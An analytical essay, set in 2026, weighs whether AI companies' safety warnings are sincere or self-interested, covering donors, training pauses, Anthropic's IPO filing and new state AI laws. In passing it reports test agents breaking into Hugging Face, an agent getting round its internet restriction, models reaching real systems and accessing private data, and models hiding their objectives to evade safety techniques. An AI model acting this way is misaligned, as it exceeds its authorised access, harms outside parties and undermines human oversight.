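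Moskovitz has said that he moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle so that he would not personally profit from them. That removes most of his private motive, but a charity that could make larger grants if the shares rose would still have a motive. Safety groups in general have a growing reason to want Anthropic to do well, because its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

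The donors have funded groups that make trouble for Anthropic, which suggests that they aren't giving to protect it. Open Philanthropy gave more than $9 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023. The center's political arm then co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic asked legislators to weaken. Open Philanthropy also gave $7.7 million in 2020 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Tallinn has supported too. The institute now wants an international ban on superintelligence, which would end Anthropic's main project. Transformer, which embarrassed Anthropic over its donation, belongs to a journalism charity that has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

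Tallinn has opposed Anthropic's business more directly. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told Semafor that he was not sure Anthropic, or anyone else, should be working on something so dangerous.

During the fight over SB 1047, critics accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of self-interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools, and they said the bill's audits would bring it customers. In July 2024 he gave up his shares and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. This was a costly signal of the kind Spence described, since the shares would have been worth more to someone who expected to profit from the bill.

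### Whether interest predicts the warning

An interest explains a warning only if someone could have predicted the warning from it. The table compares what each party did with what one would expect from its financial interest.

| Party | What its interest predicts | What it did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer rules for startups and open models | Paid for a campaign against strict state laws | Good, despite its stake in OpenAI |
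| Meta | Fewer rules, especially in California | Put $65 million into super PACs, then took back $25 million | Good |
| Nvidia | More chip exports and no slowdown | Opposed export controls and called the warnings excessive | Good |
| US government | Growth and a lead over China | Kept tests voluntary and examined Chinese models | Good |
| OpenAI | Much the same as for Anthropic | Asked for federal tests while its president funded opponents of stricter laws | Poor |
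| Anthropic | Either light rules or strict ones that hurt rivals | Paid for a campaign for stricter rules | Unclear |
| Moskovitz | Light rules, or ones that suit Anthropic | Funded groups that Anthropic's plans conflict with | Poor |
| Tallinn | Freedom for Anthropic to grow | Called for a pause | Poor |

Financial interest best predicts a company's or investor's position when a rule would clearly reduce its sales. It therefore explains opponents' warnings about innovation and China at least as well as warnings about dangerous models. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he might profit would have to dismiss Andreessen's and Huang's for the same reason.

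Commercial interest does not explain well why OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders backed opposing sides. Both companies sell closed frontier models to similar customers, and both were preparing to sell shares. Yet OpenAI's Brockman gave millions to Leading the Future, while Anthropic's Amodei gave to its opponents. Brockman's employees also disagreed with him about the company's interest. After the Bores race, they objected so strongly that he cancelled a further $25 million gift, according to NDTV Profit.

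Even when people's warnings match their financial interests, their beliefs may have come first. Tallinn was funding AI safety research about a decade before he bought shares in Anthropic, and he chose the company partly because it shared his worries. Andreessen may likewise invest in startups because he already believes that technology does more good than regulation. Their holdings alone can't show whether their investments shaped their opinions or followed from them.

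## Company conduct: what warnings cost, and whether outsiders confirmed them

A company's actions after giving a warning can reveal more than the warning itself, if those actions would hurt a bluffing company more than an honest one. Anthropic and OpenAI both lost time or business in 2026 for safety-related reasons. But some of these losses had little to do with their warnings about AI, and Anthropic announced its best-known sacrifice eleven days after a record-breaking stock market debut.

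### The Pentagon dispute and the export controls

Anthropic's most serious conflict with the US government grew out of a 2025 contract in which the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million for AI work. The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which discourages military contractors from using its products.

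In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, not human extinction or a proposed law. Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons by themselves, which is a safety argument, but he objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and said that it contained similar limits. If it did, the limits alone don't explain how the government treated Anthropic. Officials' dislike of the company may have contributed. Sacks had been accusing it of fear-mongering for months, so its warnings about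 AI could have played an indirect part.

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it will give up money for a principle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plans to sell shares, uses this episode to argue against calling the company hypocritical. But a company could sincerely oppose surveillance and still exaggerate the danger of superintelligence to get favourable rules. Anthropic also benefited from refusing, because within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

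The Commerce Department separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted the restrictions in late June. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account based on Politico's reporting, mentions the Pentagon dispute alongside the restrictions but does not say that one caused the other. The safeguards Anthropic added before the government lifted the restrictions would not have settled an argument about military contracts, so officials were probably worried about what people abroad could do with the models. Anthropic's warnings may have prompted that worry, though the government also has its own testers.

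Losses that others impose on a company are weaker evidence of its intent than losses it chooses, unless it could foresee them. Anthropic could foresee them by October, when it told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians and that it expected to keep taking such positions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that gave warnings only for profit would have had good reason to soften them, unless it was betting on a friendlier Congress after the midterms.

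### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI mostly paused after something had gone wrong. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that, for two weeks, it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept on hold, until 28 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

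In late September OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models, including any training or testing that let them use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round a restriction on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

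These were real costs for a company preparing to sell shares, but a company acting only in its own interest might have done the same. OpenAI faced possible lawsuits and investigations, and few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores the limits of its instructions. The August pause also did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Still, the pauses make it hard to believe that OpenAI's executives think their models are harmless.

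According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had reached real computer systems during security tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It suspended some security tests and paused its riskier training environments.

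### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. This makes the delay better evidence of belief in the warnings than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic had no new scandal to contain.

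The company also said how it was using the time. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built separate, tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that such measures made this more than a delay. He has a point, because moving researchers off capability work slows future models until they return. Still, 100 people are only about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

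Some of this work would appeal to any company, since the trained parameters of its best model are Anthropic's most valuable property. NDTV reports that Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where it said the purpose was to protect those parameters and its other intellectual property from theft. In November Amodei gave a second purpose, improving the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic may have added to its plans in between, or it may have stressed the commercial reason to investors and the public-spirited one to everyone else.

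The harshest account of the delay is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products. He points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. Anthropic also decides for itself how to apply its 14-day wait before using new models for research. It exempts safety research and has not said that anyone will check which work qualifies. The developer nonetheless accepts that the company did postpone something, reasoning that a false statement in a prospectus could lead to lawsuits.

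Anthropic could answer much of this criticism fairly easily by letting the independent evaluators already working inside the company see the original schedule and publish their opinion of it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would lose half of a three-month lead. But the company did not delay the products it was already selling, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

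A six-week delay is very little to people who fear the worst. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland gives the view of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. He welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that might be expected to do more than delay a training run from November to January. Amodei answers that a longer pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

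### The share sale and the price on 30 November

Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). CNBC put the figure at $93.5 billion, as cited in UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. CNBC's figure is about 15% higher, and banks can usually buy up to 15% more shares in such a sale, so both figures may be right.

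Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but they had been swinging sharply since the company's debut. The rise may therefore not have been a reward for caution, though a strategic company might have hoped for one.

| Date | Anthropic share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Sold to investors at $83; opened at $111.50 |
| 25 November | Fell as low as $73.85 |
| 27 November | Closed at $91.88, up 11.0% that day |
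| 30 November | Closed at $106.45, up 15.9% |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04, up 8% |

CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the prices for 25 November and the original sale. It describes a rally of six trading days, so the rally began before Amodei's essay appeared and continued afterwards.

Investors had several other reasons to buy that Monday. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the end of the day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also mentions an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. Another firm, Baird, began covering the company that day and predicted a share price of $125. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares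 Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) credited a general recovery in AI stocks. MarketBeat's automatically written report listed the training delay as bad news for the shares.

The timing also fits these other explanations. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, 10.5% shortly before 1 p.m. and 15.9% at the close. Investors normally react to an announcement within minutes, while index funds tend to buy near the end of the day. And anyone who had read the October prospectus already knew that Anthropic was delaying its next model by more than a month.

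Economists isolate the effect of an announcement by estimating how much the share price would have moved without it, based on the share's past movements and those of similar companies. They then check whether the actual movement differs from that estimate by more than usual. This was only the seventh day of trading in Anthropic's shares, so nobody could say what was usual. Even a perfect estimate would combine the announcement's effect with the effects of everything else that happened to Anthropic that day.

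This matters for judging the company's motives. Suppose the next model will raise Anthropic's annual sales of $81 billion by a fifth (an invented figure). Postponing that gain by six weeks would cost about $1.9 billion in sales. On 30 November the company's value rose by roughly $190 billion. If the announcement caused a hundredth of that rise, shareholders gained about as much as the company would lose in sales. But a hundredth of the rise is less than 0.2% of the share price, far too little to detect in a stock that had risen 11% on the previous trading day.

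Tech Trenches argues more broadly that every major warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financial event. Amodei's September essay, for example, appeared ten days before the company released Claude Opus 5.5. But big AI companies have such events often. If they come every 30 days, a date chosen at random has a 70% chance of falling within ten days of one. To show that Anthropic times its warnings to these events, a critic would have to find that the warnings cluster around them more than chance would predict.

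In the November essay, Amodei openly describes a commercial benefit of responsible practices. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of one, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that it sometimes works with customers too. If he is right, safety measures recover part of their cost by attracting staff and customers.

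### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Under American law, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or leaves out an important fact, which makes the prospectus a useful check on what the company says elsewhere.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risks. Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that there may be no insurer able to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Long lists of risks are normal, as the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of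 risks*. But David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, says this is "not an ordinary technology risk".

The filing's passages on regulation, which Lansing (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, contradict the theory that Anthropic expects rules to protect it. Anthropic warns that the rules it supports could raise its costs, limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". It does not present regulation as an advantage in any of these passages.

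But companies use this part of a prospectus to list what could go wrong, so one that privately expected regulation to hurt its rivals more would have little reason to say so there. Anthropic also says only that the rules *could* slow its growth, which would be true even if it thought this unlikely. When it discusses standards for the whole industry, it warns about slower growth but doesn't say that competitors would do better.

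The political risks are easier to believe, because some had already happened. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic warns of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Lansing quotes its complaint that regulators have used its disclosures to examine it more closely than less open competitors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the company's statements about danger also "may be used against us in litigation". After an accident, a lawyer could quote Amodei to show that Anthropic knew the risk. Anthropic's warnings may therefore hurt it in court, whereas Philip Morris hoped that supporting regulation would help it there.

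Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how it could harm other people. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. This is partly because a prospectus is written for investors, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same omission in developers' technical documents.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot", along with Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as routine. In his view, it wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Nolan, by contrast, calls the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company has given before a share sale. He is comparing the filing with an ordinary prospectus, while Mowshowitz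 is comparing it with Amodei's essays, which are more alarming.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was not using fear to sell its shares. A company that talked of catastrophe to boast about how powerful its product is, as critics sometimes suggest, would have given investors its most frightening warnings. His reading does support the suspicion that Anthropic adjusts its account of the danger to suit its audience, though some of the difference may be the work of the lawyers and bankers who help write any prospectus.

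He also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later Amodei asked for a law to slow this process. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic is afraid to slow down alone. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait suggest he was slightly too pessimistic.

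Lansing suspects that the legal duty to disclose also affects what Anthropic says in public. In September Amodei affirmed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Lansing argues that Amodei could hardly have denied them after the company had filed a draft prospectus confirming the danger. The filing may explain his response to Coxon, but Amodei had been giving such warnings for years before Anthropic planned to sell shares.

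### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, it would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an accusation that the company had already removed smaller commitments, including one to plan for pauses, without openly admitting it.

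Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. This may well be true, but if so, it was also true in 2023, when the company made its pledge to pause. Such a pledge doesn't restrict a company until it requires a pause, and Anthropic changed the terms as that point was getting closer. The pledge is now much weaker evidence of the company's sincerity.

The revision came in the same week as the break with the Pentagon. Anthropic dropped a promise that might have made it lose the race, but stood by a refusal that lost it the government's business. Always putting safety first can't explain both decisions, and neither can always putting profit first. By November no pledge obliged Anthropic to delay, so the delay is better evidence of what the company believes than a required one would have been. But without a pledge, the public can't rely on the company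 to do the same next time.

### Two models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Amodei was then in charge of research at OpenAI. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built a similar model with about $50,000 of computing time.

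Critics have since cited GPT-2 as a false alarm that brought OpenAI publicity. Outside researchers found that readers often considered its text credible and that extremists could have adapted it to write propaganda. But nobody showed that it was dangerous enough to justify withholding it from the public for nine months. OpenAI had admitted its uncertainty and called the decision an experiment, which is easier to defend than the newspapers' claim that it had built something too dangerous to release.

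In April 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim. It said Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, could use it. This would give them time to repair their software before attackers got similar tools.

This time a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, tested the claim. It gave Mythos Preview its own hacking tasks, and the model completed 73% of those at expert level, which no model could do a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute did not claim that the model could break into well-protected systems.

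The institute partners with Anthropic and needs the company's permission to test unreleased models, but it designed and scored the tests itself. Software makers also supplied evidence. Mozilla said it had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product.

These results confirm that the model was dangerous, but not that Anthropic had to withhold it or that caution was its only motive. The security company AISLE gave small open-weight models some of the faulty code that Mythos Preview had identified, and several of them spotted the same flaws, though their task was easier because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. A few weeks later, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was sold to the public with safeguards, did about as well as Mythos Preview in its tests. By then, Altman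 had accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, comparing it to someone who builds a bomb and sells bomb shelters.

Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, so releasing an expensive model to a small group may have suited it anyway. But Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. If so, that was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay. The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

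An outside group also checked Anthropic's warning that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside the company from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also found that AI was mostly helping human researchers, which falls well short of building its own successor without them.

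### Hugging Face, and what confirmation proves

The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as a company's claim about its own product, because the victim disclosed it first. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later examined the incident and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other.

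OpenAI had little to gain from this news, which embarrassed it and led to the pauses in its training. Hugging Face also had no interest in promoting fear of AI, since its business depends on people sharing models freely. The attack confirmed that developers can lose control of agents they are testing, and that the agents can then harm outsiders. It didn't confirm that AI could wipe out humanity, which remains a prediction.

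A hypothetical example shows how much outside confirmation can reveal about a company's motives. Suppose a company is equally likely to be one that makes up dangers, one that uses real dangers for its own advantage, or one that sincerely warns of real dangers. Suppose also that outsiders confirm 10% of made-up dangers and 80% of real ones. If they confirm the danger this company warned of, the chance that the company made it up falls from 33% to about 6%. The chances of the other two possibilities both rise to about 47%, because a real danger is just as easy to confirm whatever the company hopes to gain from it.

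DuPont's CFCs were a real danger, and the company still stood to profit from limits on them. A company that reports a real danger can choose when to report it, which other dangers to leave out and which remedy to recommend. The tests of Mythos Preview are a good reason for some control over models that can hack. But nobody can tell from the tests whether a law should set its threshold at $500 million in revenue, or who should license the testers, and those are the terms a company would profit from.

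## The laws that passed and whom they favour

If AI companies warned of danger to get protection from competitors, that protection should appear in the laws that followed. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union was regulating general-purpose ones. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Critics have feared such a requirement as a barrier to competitors since Altman proposed licences in 2023.

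| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Reports on new models and serious incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
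| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Attorney general; up to $3 million per violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (signed September 2026) | Auditors of AI | Standards and a public register for auditors | The state can withdraw an auditor's designation |
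| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers of any size; extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; the largest models also need risk tests, incident reports and security | European Commission, since August 2026; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

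### What the state laws require

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, so its wording matters more than usual. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals only with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't cover a model that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race, even if it rejects a large number of them.

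All three states also exclude catastrophes that involve already public information or lawful federal government activity, and those to which the model did not materially contribute, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. A large developer writes its own safety framework, publishes it and must then follow it. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to promise as little as possible. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $81 billion, takes in about every six and a half minutes.

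The bill was originally stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents. They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. They also kept companies' assessments of internally used models out of public view.

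New York's bill changed in a similar way before it became law. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act dropped that ban. MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that the changes were meant to align the act with California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the companies' reports.

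Unlike the two earlier laws, Illinois's requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are obeying the law. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws. But the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote, and can't block a release.

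### The $500 million threshold

The heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ training calculations and $500 million in revenue the previous year. The computing threshold alone excludes nearly every startup. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million.

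The definition also protects most companies that adapt somebody else's model. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself. The business in Sacks's example, which runs many small custom models, would therefore normally be exempt, even if all of them were built from a frontier model. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

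The history of the revenue threshold also counts against the moat theory. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to placate opponents, which exempted companies with revenue between the two figures from the requirements tied to the threshold. Those companies were more likely than any startup to become serious competitors to Anthropic. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller companies more access to computing power, though only if the legislature paid for it. Anthropic supported the bill even though a company trying to keep out competitors would not want the higher threshold or CalCompute.

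Startup investors say the exemptions are not enough. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that parts of the law took account of startups' needs. But he said that by regulating how AI is developed, the law risked squeezing startups out and entrenching the biggest companies.

He has a point about frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. They still have to publish a basic report on each new model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, and report serious incidents within 15 days. But the basic report has to include little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the law's fines apply only to large developers. These duties seem unlikely to put a company out of business if it has $140 million to spend on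 training.

The investors' worry about the future is better founded. If chips become twice as powerful at the same price, training a model above the threshold will cost about $70 million, and SB 53 will cover more companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation. A startup could reasonably expect its exemption to shrink.

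The companies most likely to suffer are those that have just passed both thresholds, because they will have to pay for an Illinois audit out of much smaller revenue than OpenAI's or Google's. Very few companies are in this position now. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that large developers will also pay "proportional fees" towards the cost of running the law. If the state bases these fees on revenue, they will not add to the smaller companies' disadvantage.

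### The liability shield that did not survive

SB 813 at first favoured AI developers much more obviously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which private organisations approved by the attorney general would certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would protect the developer from liability unless the misconduct was intentional.

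Suppose a patient sues the developer of a medical chatbot that gave her bad advice. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the developer could have won by producing its certificate. By May, a certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the patient could try to disprove, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

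The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 lacks even that presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that meets the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The patient's lawyer could argue that the audit was superficial, and a jury could agree. An audit that found problems might even help the patient's case.

The law also does not require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as voluntary and calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The two laws prepare for compulsory audits but do not require them.

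Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, had the clearest interest in the bill, although it was not an AI developer. It told the Senate committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations qualified to become certifiers. The legal protection in the original bill would have given developers a strong reason to buy certification, which Fathom hoped to sell. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was still planning to offer companies some legal protection in return for certification. Fathom may well believe that certification makes AI safer, but the arrangement fits the pattern Yandle described, in which some supporters of a regulation profit from it.

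Developers could still influence the auditors who examine them. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Auditors may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditors work in much the same way, and a company can replace one it finds too strict.

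### What the companies asked for and what they got

The table compares requests by OpenAI and Anthropic with the results. Getting what they asked for doesn't prove that they caused it.

| Law | What they wanted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI: lighter duties for general-purpose models | Separate, lighter duties, with extra ones for the largest models | Mostly got its way |
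| SB 53 | Anthropic: disclosure | Disclosure without audits | Got its way |
| SB 53 | OpenAI: federal or European agreements to count as compliance | Possible only for incident reports, and only under comparable federal rules | Mostly lost |
| RAISE Act | Both: one national standard | A state law close to California's | Partly got their way |
| SB 315 | Both: the bill, including audits | Yearly audits of large developers | Got their way; the audits bind only them and their largest competitors |
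| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Neither registered a position on SB 813 before its July 2026 hearing | Voluntary audits | Nothing to compare |
| Federal law | OpenAI: compulsory tests; Anthropic: also a power to block models | A voluntary accord | Lost |

SB 53 is Anthropic's clearest success. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all were reporting consistently. The law therefore made Anthropic's existing practice compulsory for its large competitors. Dickinson warns that dominant companies like to do this. But the committee says the bill was based on the recommendations of a group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Disclosure was the main option left after the veto, so legislators might have chosen it without Anthropic's support.

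Illinois is the best test of whether the companies are willing to accept a burden. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315, which includes audits, although OpenAI had opposed a California bill with audits two years earlier. Rewind 93.5 reports that Anthropic was among those whose concerns led to amendments clarifying who could perform an audit, what it should cover and how auditors should protect confidential information. These amendments don't reveal Anthropic's motives, because a sincere company and one hoping for an easy audit would both want competent auditors who can keep secrets.

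There is better evidence that the companies' warnings influenced how legislators understood the problem. The Assembly committee's staff cited predictions by Altman and Amodei, in their analysis of SB 53, about when AI might match people at nearly all mental tasks. A year later, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), they quoted at length from Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's framework to explain the case for audits. Legislators therefore read a company's description of the danger, and its preferred remedy, in an official briefing. They then passed a law that did not require the audits Anthropic wanted.

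The federal government has adopted even less of what the companies requested. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It suits Meta and Nvidia, which opposed strict rules, at least as well as the two companies that asked for them.

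### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of the cost of AI regulation concern the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that setting up a quality management system (the internal procedures that the rules require) would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain.

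The Center for Data Innovation then used the research to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It said a business with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 to introduce one high-risk system. The centre belongs to a think tank that technology companies help to fund. The original researchers replied that the centre had misused their work by applying the costs far too widely. They said many businesses had no high-risk systems and others already had suitable procedures. They had an interest too, since the Commission had paid for their study and was promoting the law.

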